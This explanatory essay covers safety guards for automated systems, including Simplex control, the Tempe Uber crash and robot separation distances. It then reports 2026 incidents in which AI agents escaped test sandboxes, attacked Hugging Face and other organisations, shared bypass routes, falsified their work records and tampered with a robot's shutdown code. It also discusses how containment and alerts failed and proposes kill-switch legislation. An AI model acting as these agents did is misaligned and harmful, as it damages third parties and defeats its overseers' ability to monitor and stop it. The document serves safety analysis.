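Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose researchers had found a better production process. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control program had stopped the plant and cost thousands of dollars. Running the program on three computers and using the majority's output would not have helped. If engineers upgraded only one computer, the other two would outvote it and the improvement would have no effect. If they upgraded two and the new program had a fault, the two faulty computers would outvote the one still running the old program.

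Sha and colleagues' alternative, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. A complex controller does the job as well as possible but may contain unknown faults. A safety controller does it less well, but engineers have shown that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module chooses which controller's commands reach the machine.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two programs that sort a list, one slow but proven correct and the other fast but unproven. A small checking program lets the fast one reorder the items but not add, delete or change any, then confirms that they are in order, which takes much less work than sorting them. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list, so the result is always correct.

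A command to a machine is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether it is the right one. The decision module therefore checks where the command would lead. In each control cycle it works as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the machine's state after one cycle of obeying it.
3. The module checks whether the safety controller could still keep the machine safe from that state.
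4. If so, the module passes the command on, whether or not it is a good one.
5. If not, the safety controller takes over.

*Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the safety controller can always recover. A machine that starts inside this region stays there, because the module blocks any command that would take it out. In one demonstration, Sha and colleagues had a computer balance an upside-down pendulum and invited the audience to put faults into the control program. They reported that the audience's changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

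The Boeing 777 used a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, and its secondary controller used control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha says the normal controller should keep the aircraft within limits the secondary one can handle.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee depends on the safety controller and the decision module running correctly in every cycle, and that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three share a computer, an operating system crash can stop them together. Sha suggested putting the safety controller on a programmable chip, where such a crash would not stop it, but it would still need correct readings and working brakes.

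### Handing over in time

The module has to switch before the machine is in danger. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car going 100 mph two feet from a wall, which hasn't crashed yet but which no controller could stop in time.

Suppose that a car is approaching a wall at 45 mph, or 20.1 metres per second, and that its safety controller can brake at 7 metres per second squared. It needs

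20.1² / (2 × 7) = 28.9 metres

to stop. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres before the next check, so the module has to switch at least 31 metres from the wall. A safety controller that braked half as hard would have to take over about 60 metres away. The complex controller would then have much less freedom, however well it drove.

The calculation also assumes that the road is dry and the brakes are good. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee is invalid if the real machine differs significantly from the model behind the guarantee. Designers can allow for such differences by switching earlier, which again restricts the complex controller.

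Proving in advance that the safety controller works can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system is running. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. With this method, the safety controller can also be a learned program, provided that the checks are sound.

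### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and it can also protect an aircraft when its pilot fails. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force had begun fitting in 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

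The system needed the aircraft's position and motion, the height of the ground, and a recovery manoeuvre that would work, whatever the pilot's reason for diving. Pilots fly low deliberately, so a system that intervened too early would be a nuisance and perhaps a danger.

The standards body ASTM International published F3269, a practice for unmanned aircraft, in 2017 and extended it to aircraft more generally in 2021. In the design it describes, a safety monitor tracks the aircraft and a complex function, and a switch passes control to a recovery function if the aircraft approaches a limit. The design requires strong evidence that the monitor, switch and recovery function work, so less evidence is needed for the complex function. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 2017 edition as an industry endorsement of guarding learned software with conventional programs.

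Hobbs and colleagues say that developers can change the main controller without proving the safeguard again. This matters for learned software because clean test results for one version don't carry over to a retrained one. But Hobbs and colleagues do not consider run-time assurance a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. A bad controller would trigger the safeguard constantly and might never finish its task.

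### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's radar first detected her when she was about 107 metres away, more than three times the stopping distance in the wall example.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
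|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

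Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's designers had also not designed it to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was programmed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the danger and the operator was supposed to take over if necessary, but the software did not warn her that the delay had begun.

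Even without the delay, the program could not have avoided the collision within its braking limits. It could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared and could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds. If the program calculated that it could not avoid a collision, it did not brake hard even to make the impact less severe. It sounded an alert and began slowing gently 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

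Police estimated that the car itself could brake harder, averaging 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph, and the recorded speeds imply that about 22 metres remained when the program detected the emergency. Immediate full braking might therefore have just prevented the collision, and would at least have greatly reduced the speed of impact.

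### Why the factory braking was off

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for this. Their radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which system's commands took priority if both sent them.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to move out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. The NTSB still found that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of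 protection.

Uber relied on the operator instead, as Boeing relied on pilots after overriding the 737 MAX's column switch. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause, and it also blamed Uber's weak supervision and safety culture. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one less than five months before the crash.

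After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own software was driving, so that the conflict between the two systems could be resolved. It also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions and to brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. That shows Uber had corrected the known mistake, but software revised after a crash should do well on the same crash.

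Uber's cars had driven the 11-mile test route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles. Testing alone could show with 99% confidence that a car does no worse than that rate only if the car drove about 460 million miles without a fatal accident, roughly 800 times the distance Uber's cars had driven on the route.

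### Guards that have to see

Volvo's system could have helped at Tempe, but it could not have protected the car against every mistake. To explain why, Bloomfield and Rushby divide a self-driving car's software into two parts. The perception software builds a model of the car's surroundings, including the road, other vehicles and pedestrians. The action software uses that model to choose how to drive.

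Engineers can guard the action software with conventional programs. If the perception software detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, a short physics calculation can determine whether a proposed speed is safe. But if it misses the pedestrian, a fatal command will pass the same check. A guard with its own perception doesn't depend on that software, but reliably recognising pedestrians, signs and road layouts usually requires learned software, which also needs a guard.

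Learned perception can also fail in ways that are hard to anticipate. Changes to an image too small for a person to see can make a program classify it differently, and a sticker can make the program misread a traffic sign. Methods that guarantee resistance to such changes work only for fairly simple programs. Bloomfield and Rushby add that such resistance is not enough, because a program can be consistently wrong about what is on the road.

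One option is a guard that measures distance by radar and brakes for anything in the way. Designers can build it without learned software, but it detects only some dangers and can respond only by braking. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted American road accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. They also report tests in which current automatic braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

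Simple guards may still be useful. Accidents have many causes, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve, so a guard may not need to understand how the danger arose. It must still choose the right response without too many false alarms. Designers who do not trust their perception software may even delay the response to avoid false alarms, as Uber did with its one-second delay.

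### Diversity, layers and narrow conditions

Bloomfield and Rushby propose three ways to reduce the trust that a car's designers place in learned perception.

For a car's guard, diversity can mean different sensors, or perception software with a different design and training. This usually helps, as it does with separately written programs, but some situations are hard for every version. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of tests would have included such an event. They also warn that unusual cases do not seem to become much rarer as developers collect more of them.

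Layering puts a second learned system between the main one and a simple backup. Nuclear plants are layered similarly, with ordinary controls, a system that keeps the plant within limits, and an emergency shutdown. If a car's main software mistakes an object ahead for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, a simple backup would eventually detect an obstruction and brake hard. A cautious middle layer could detect the unidentified object sooner and change lanes.

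The middle layer makes a crude backup tolerable by reducing how often it brakes. In an illustrative case, the main software needs intervention once every 1,000 miles and the middle layer resolves nine cases in ten, so the backup brakes only once every 10,000 miles. The safety argument still depends on the backup, so a mistaken estimate of the middle layer's reliability affects comfort more than safety. But the argument fails for any danger the backup cannot detect.

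Bloomfield and Rushby's third proposal is to use several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar and emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while longer-range cameras and a speed cap might suit a motorway. A detector would recognise the conditions and select the backup. Recognising a motorway is easier than recognising everything on it, but the detector would still need strong evidence of its own reliability, since a wrong choice could leave the car with an unsuitable backup.

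Designers can also change the task so that a conventional safeguard can handle the hazard. For example, a shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to recognise cyclists, but its owner gives up the flexibility of driving on ordinary roads.

### A detector with a known range

Researchers have tried to build a simple guard that can see well enough for ordinary roads. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, start from an earlier design that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Its detector does not identify objects, only whether something is there. Its designers proved that it detects an object at distance x if the object's height is at least

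kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. This turns the smallest object that matters into a speed limit. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The detector is then certain to find an object half a metre high within 30 metres, which lets the car in the wall example travel at about 44 mph. If it has to stop for objects only 0.3 metres high, the guaranteed range falls to 10 metres and the speed to about 25 mph.

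The earlier design could only bring the car to a complete stop. Bansal and colleagues, including Sha, instead have the guard report to the learned software which limit its plan would break and request another plan. The guard must also approve the new plan, and it stops the car only if that plan fails too.

Bansal and colleagues also let the guard use lane positions from the learned software, so that it does not have to stop for an object in another lane. Safety standards normally prohibit this reliance on the learned software. They set out conditions under which the earlier guarantee still holds, for example when lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection. That guarantee covers only failures to detect obstacles, so the car still needs protection from errors in lane detection.

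### Keeping a robot at a distance

A system can guard against some hazards without recognizing them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can measure its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, whatever its learned software commands. They say many robots can have similar "virtual cages".

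Protecting a person beside a robot arm is almost as simple. A scanner measures the distance between them, and a safety controller stops the arm if they get too close. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, slowing at a constant rate.

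| Movement | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person, until the robot stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot, before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot, while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Total | | 0.89 m |

The robot must therefore begin to stop when the person is about 0.9 metres away. Designers add allowances for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can reach past the scanner before the scanner responds.

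A more capable sensor can require a larger gap between a person and a robot if it takes longer to react. If a learned vision system took 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, the person and the robot would together cover another 1.04 metres, and the required distance would more than double to 1.93 metres.

The calculation does not involve the program that plans the robot's movements, so the robot's owner can replace that program with a learned one without changing the distance, as long as the limits on speed, load and stopping time remain and the program cannot alter the safety controller. But the robot must be safe when it stops. An arm that stops while holding a pan of hot oil or pressing someone against a wall may still cause harm.

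### Rules for learned software in machines

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers its use in a workplace. The new edition includes safety requirements for people and robots working close together, such as monitored separation, that were previously in a separate document. It treats the robot, its tool, the workpiece and the surroundings as one application, because even a slow arm can be dangerous if it is holding a knife.

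In 2024, ISO and the IEC published a separate technical report on learned software, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It supplements the general approach of IEC 61508 with advice but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology by whether engineers can assess it with existing safety standards, can assess it only with additional methods, or have no adequate method yet. It also covers how a machine uses the technology. Software that performs a safety function needs the most scrutiny, but software outside the safety function can still affect safety by making that function act more often.

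If a new planning program brings a robot arm too close to people 100 times a day instead of once, dangerous failures become 100 times as frequent, even though the separation system has not changed. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor to the report, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn its advice into requirements.

The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation is due to apply from January 20, 2027. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an outside body must assess safety components, and systems built into machines, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to perform safety functions. This requirement does not cover a learned program that only plans a robot's movements if a conventional system performs the safety functions. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to keep learned software separate from the safety functions.

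The regulation also requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour never make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A virtual cage can keep the machine within its movement space, but keeping it to its task is harder, particularly for a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language.

### Robots directed by language models

Developers now use language models to turn requests into plans for robots. In 2025 Ravichandran and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a guard called RoboGuard against attempts to trick such robots into dangerous actions. A language model that the attacker could not reach turned general safety rules into precise limits suited to the robot's surroundings. A conventional program then checked the robot's plan against those limits and changed it where necessary. The guard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried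 out from 92% to below 2.5%.

This is a large improvement, and the guard did not noticeably interfere with safe plans. But 2.5% is still 1 unsafe plan in 40, so someone who can keep trying may eventually get one through. The conventional program can also enforce only the limits it receives. If the guard's language model fails to identify a danger, the program will approve the plan, just as a car's action guard approves a path through an undetected pedestrian.

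Other dangers do not involve excessive speed or force. Also in 2025, Hundt and colleagues asked language models to judge tasks for a robot, and some models accepted an instruction to take away a person's mobility aid. The models were older than those now in use, and the researchers did not test working robots. Still, a robot could carry out that instruction slowly, gently and at a permitted distance from everyone, so a separation monitor would not stop it.

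A sequence of permitted steps can also be dangerous. *When Your Agent Has Arms* (van der Laan, 2026) describes a robot cell that reads a sensor, detects an abnormal pressure and corrects it. Every step is authorised, but the correction may cause an accident if the reading is false. Van der Laan recommends checking each action against everything that has happened before it. His article promotes a product that does this, and the experiments he cites were run only in software, so they do not show how often robots fail this way.

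Stopping a robot is simpler than judging its plans, provided that the stop mechanism is independent of the software controlling the robot. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2026 that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes interfered with the program that handled its shutdown button. The button was physical, but it relied on code that the model could edit. A button that cut the current to the motors would have stopped the robot whatever the model did to the code, although the loss of power might have made it fall.

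## AI agents that act through computer networks, 2023–2026

Cutting the current to a robot's motors stops it, whatever its software does. An AI agent that works through computer networks has no motors, and carries out tasks by running programs, sending messages or making payments, often on other people's machines. Such agents spread after 2023, when OpenAI connected its chatbot ChatGPT to outside tools. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of real organisations during tests that both companies believed had no connection to the internet.

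### Why put a safeguard outside the agent

The argument for giving these agents an independent safeguard has three premises:

1. Some of an agent's actions are costly, and nobody can undo them.
2. Confidence in a model's conduct rests on training and tests.
3. A check within the agent's reach can fail along with the agent.

If all three are true, an agent's owner should keep some limits where the agent cannot change them, at least for actions that could do a lot of damage.

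Only some of an AI agent's mistakes are hard to undo. A person can throw away a bad draft or repeat a failed search. But *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident in which a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers. Removing the package did not undo what it had already done on those computers.

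The premise about training and tests follows because testing has limits and learned models are too opaque for engineers to find what the tests miss by inspection.

The Therac-25 showed how a check can fail by accident along with the program that contains it. An agent can also interfere with a check while pursuing its task. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined records of the OpenAI agents' work and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, always on a small scale. A monitor that used only those records would have relied on the agents' own account of their actions.

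The premises justify a safeguard separate from the agent, but it need not be hardware. The argument also depends on the safeguard being able to recognise a harmful action, which the premises don't establish. Saxby could lock a railway signal's lever because the signal moves only if the lever does, but on a network, a request that steals a file can look the same as one that fetches it with permission.

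### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby call the approach behind this argument the dependability perspective. Designers who take it trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, the last of which engineers can build and check by conventional methods. Engineers had earlier treated bought-in software of uncertain origin in much the same way. Supporters of the opposing view, the trustworthiness perspective, think developers can justify confidence in the model itself through careful training, internal limits and automated examination.

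Most real designs fall between the two, depending on how much their safety argument relies on the model behaving well. Bloomfield and Rushby, who argue from near the dependability end, complain that people at the other end often fail to assess realistically how much harm is possible and how much confidence that calls for. But they accept that both approaches are needed, because many guards have to use AI to perceive their surroundings.

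Bloomfield and Rushby's own approach is difficult to apply to agents. Catching an error before it does harm requires a precise definition of an error, and nobody can write a complete one for an agent that might do any kind of office work. For general-purpose AI, they therefore give more weight to resilience, the ability to recover after a failure. They say that resilience is not directly applicable where the harm is irreversible, and the argument for an independent safeguard starts from those cases.

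A trustworthy model would not need a complete list of forbidden actions, because it could judge each case by its purpose. Some evidence suggests that training and instructions help. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked outside systems during the same kind of test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Some agents in the incident also declined to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

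A hundredfold improvement is large, but its value depends on how many agents are running. Suppose that each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of attempting a forbidden action, and that a company runs 10,000 of them. About 100 will attempt it. If the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, the expected number falls to one, and the chance that at least one agent makes an attempt is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 = 0.63.

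The sum treats the agents as independent. In July they weren't, because agents that found a way past a restriction told others about it.

Developers also need a safeguard besides trust in the model during training and testing, even if they expect training to make it trustworthy, because they do not yet know whether it is. Companies test a model before release to find out what it can do, and Anthropic says that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only with proper containment. All the 2026 incidents below took place during training or testing.

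### Three failures of containment in 2026

| Event | Barrier the company relied on | What the barrier consisted of | What ended the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, July | Sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access | Software: the sandboxes, network rules and a shared server that supplied program packages | Many runs stopped on July 12 for unknown reasons, and OpenAI's staff began stopping the rest after an alert on July 19 |
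| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, from April | A test network without internet access | A setting that was wrong, and a sentence in the model's instructions | One model stopped its own attack, and Anthropic halted all such tests on July 23 |
| An OpenAI training run, September 20 | A stored copy of the web in place of the live internet | Software that filtered network traffic | A person stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert |

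In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and use weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests from customers. Agents reached the internet on July 8 and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages without permission, 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part, though many may never have seen the messages.

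Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and read more than OpenAI's own summary of events. But they had to rely on AI tools for much of the analysis, and they describe these tools as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published.

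OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

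Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If the runs were independent, a trial of 10,000 would have missed the problem about two times in three. (Four of the six used the same fictional scenario, so a trial without that scenario would have been likelier still to miss it.)

The false instruction that the network was offline made matters worse. One model, Mythos 5, correctly wrote in its reasoning that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, but it concluded from the instruction and its own misreading of other evidence that it was in a simulation. The rule it had learned in training was suitable but gave no protection because the model had the facts wrong, as when a self-driving car's software plans a safe path around the wrong obstacles. An older model, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic finds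 this encouraging but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The September incident did much less damage. An agent in training sent about 20 queries to a public chatbot while trying to answer a question about a blog post. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to the company's account quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The monitoring did detect this attempt. OpenAI also says that its training process already penalised this behaviour correctly. Because the penalty comes after the action, it can make a repetition less likely but cannot prevent the first occurrence.

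### Would hardware have helped?

Either correct configuration or an unplugged cable would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but the misunderstanding that left the network connection open could just as easily have left the cable plugged in. Both companies lacked a proof test, such as trying to open a public web page from the test machine before each series of runs. Anthropic lists this kind of validation among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

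The September incident also came from a gap in configuration, which OpenAI closed by blocking the traffic at two independent layers. But a filter has to cover every route out, and nobody can be sure that the list of routes is complete. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the restrictions OpenAI had strengthened after July proved insufficient. A machine with no physical connection to the internet has no such routes to block. The September run used a stored copy of the web, so in principle it could have worked without a connection, although large training clusters run many jobs at once and some of them need one.

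The events of July are the strongest case for hardware interlocks. The package server had to fetch software from the internet and deliver it to the sandboxes, so the agents were isolated only if the server had no fault they could exploit. OpenAI dealt with the faults it had found by July 6 and resumed testing the next day. By July 8, agents had internet access again through a fault nobody had known about. Similarly, after AECL dealt with the faults it had found in the Therac-25, the machine failed again because of one it had not known about.

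A data diode is a link with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other, so data can travel in only one direction. This protection does not depend on finding every fault. If an inward-facing diode had been the only connection to the test network, OpenAI could have sent in packages, but no request from an agent could have reached Hugging Face. Staff would have had to choose the packages in advance, which would have slowed their work. The diode would not have protected OpenAI's own research cluster, where agents gained full administrator access by July 19, because the cluster was on the agents' side of it.

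Removing the package server from these tests would have closed the same route without any hardware, and OpenAI did remove it from that research environment on July 20. OpenAI therefore also had a choice between a simple barrier, made by cutting the connection with or without hardware, and a complicated one that it would try to make faultless.

In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that companies need several overlapping, independent controls, and that models may attack those controls. The company now isolates high-risk work at two levels, in the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, and tries to keep programs from changing their own network boundaries. This is a sound use of independence, but as with the Triconex safety controllers, multiplying the two levels' failure probabilities would exaggerate the benefit when an agent is searching for a way through. As far as the investigators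 could tell, the agents did not intend to harm anyone's network, but they tried one route after another until they found an open one.

### Alerts that stopped nothing

Detection was often better than the response. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchange messages and reach the internet when it should have done neither. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not have to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks after the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the May and June events as among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

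OpenAI then changed its rules, saying in August that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September, monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. But the automatic stop did not work, and the staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped. If the alert was one of the most severe, they took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

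A reactor's protection system automatically cuts the current to the control rods. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be automatic in severe cases too. It could test such a stop regularly by triggering it on an unimportant run. It could also make the stop fail-safe by letting each run continue only while a separate system keeps renewing its permission, so that a broken link or an unanswered alert would halt it. The drawback would be spurious trips, but an interrupted training run can usually restart from a saved copy, so a false alarm would be far less disruptive than one at a power station.

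### An agent that pays invoices

Payments are well suited to an independent safeguard because every payment has an amount, a time and a destination that the safeguard can check. For example, a company's agent might read suppliers' invoices and request payments, while only a separate device holds the key that authorises them. The device signs a payment only if it is for no more than $2,000, is one of the first ten that day, and goes to an approved supplier's account. For larger payments, a person must press a button on the device.

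However badly the agent behaves, the most the company can lose without a press of the button is

amount per payment × payments per day × days until somebody notices.

If the accounts department checks once every three days, that is

$2,000 × 10 × 3 = $60,000.

The limit stays the same even if the company replaces the model or a criminal takes control of it. Without the device, the limit would be the account balance.

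The device cannot tell a fraudulent invoice from a real one. A dishonest supplier on the list can bill the company $1,900 for goods it never delivered, and the payment will meet all three conditions. Detecting this takes judgement about orders, deliveries and prices, which is the agent's job. Suppose that 2,000 invoices arrive in a year, that 1 in 500 is fraudulent, and that the agent catches 90% of the fraudulent ones. The expected number it misses is

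2,000 × 1/500 × 0.1 = 0.4,

which costs at most $800 a year at $2,000 each. An agent that caught 99% would reduce this to $80, and no setting on the device could achieve the same without also blocking honest suppliers.

These figures assume that the agent's mistakes are scattered, and a better model reduces the losses from such mistakes. But if a dishonest supplier discovers a form of invoice that the agent always accepts, the mistake becomes systematic and the supplier can exploit it every day. The loss then rises towards $20,000 a day, the limit that the device enforces.

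The approval button helps only if people press it rarely enough to think about each payment. If 1 invoice in 50 is above the cap, an employee decides on about 40 a year. If the company lowers the cap until half the invoices need approval, she decides on 1,000 a year, of which about two are fraudulent, and will probably start pressing the button as readily as the Therac-25's operators pressed P. The device also needs its own screen to show the amount and the recipient, so that she doesn't approve payments without seeing their true details, as Bybit's staff did.

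Most of this protection depends on the agent being unable to change the limits. If the agent can add suppliers to the list or change their bank details, the restriction on destinations is worthless. A bank could enforce the same limits in software on its own servers, and for most companies that would be enough. A sealed device adds protection against someone who takes over the company's computers and raises the limits there, as long as nobody can change the device's settings over the network.

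Existing tools for agents work partly this way. Security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* recommend giving each agent its own identity, with permission for one task, and sending its requests through a gateway that checks for unusual behaviour. One of them also recommends credentials that expire. If the payment agent's credentials expired at the end of each day unless a person who had checked the accounts renewed them, a fault could continue unnoticed for at most one day instead of three, and the maximum loss would fall from $60,000 to $20,000.

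Many other actions cannot be limited by a numerical cap, since one short message can reveal a password and one command can delete a database. The owner can make some of these actions reversible instead. A backup that the agent cannot erase allows a deleted database to be restored, and a one-day delay on outgoing payments gives people time to cancel them. No similar measure can undo the disclosure of a secret once somebody has read it.

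### Bills for a kill switch

Legislators in the United States have concentrated on a different safeguard, the ability to shut a model down. On July 23, 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill to require a kill switch (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face two days earlier, but the draft is dated July 13, so work on the bill began before that disclosure.

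The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off users and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

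Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. But the definition excludes anything that happens in structured testing. OpenAI's July incident and all of Anthropic's began in tests, so a company could argue that the emergency power did not apply. The government could reply that an attack on another company's computers is no longer part of a test, and the text does not resolve the question.

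It also does not specify what the switch should consist of, whether it must be independent of the model, or how often companies should test it. The Secretary could address these matters in rules and would have to publish voluntary standards. The failure of OpenAI's automatic stop in September suggests that regular testing should be required.

An attempt to speed a separate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, through the Senate failed on September 16. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced a bill of the same name in the House on September 24. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, which reports both events, it could be months before President Trump signs any such bill. He may not want to, because he has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

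### No single plug

Critics object that there is nothing for a switch to disconnect. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that shutting down AI in one building could be trivially easy, by cutting the power or the network, but that doing so worldwide might mean shutting down the internet. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that connects the model to its tools and memory. The harness can be 20 or 30 lines of code on any computer, and if one company's model becomes unavailable, the harness can send its requests to another company's model.

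OpenAI's experience partly supports them. On July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but it then found another version still running and shut that down on July 29. Even within its own systems, OpenAI needed ten days from the July 19 alert to find everything.

Still, the objection is strongest against a universal switch, which the Lieu and Moran bill does not propose. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can stop it for every harness at once. The harness may then use a substitute, but the substitute may be less capable, and an agent that needs the strongest model will perform worse. The switch cannot stop models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot recall the copies.

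Others worry that a shutdown would itself harm users who depend on AI, for whom "off" is not a safe state. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses have built AI so deeply into their work that a sudden shutdown could disrupt them overnight. Derek Bambauer, a colleague of Nguyen's, adds that defenders would lose AI tools that find and repair software weaknesses, and that customers might turn to foreign competitors.

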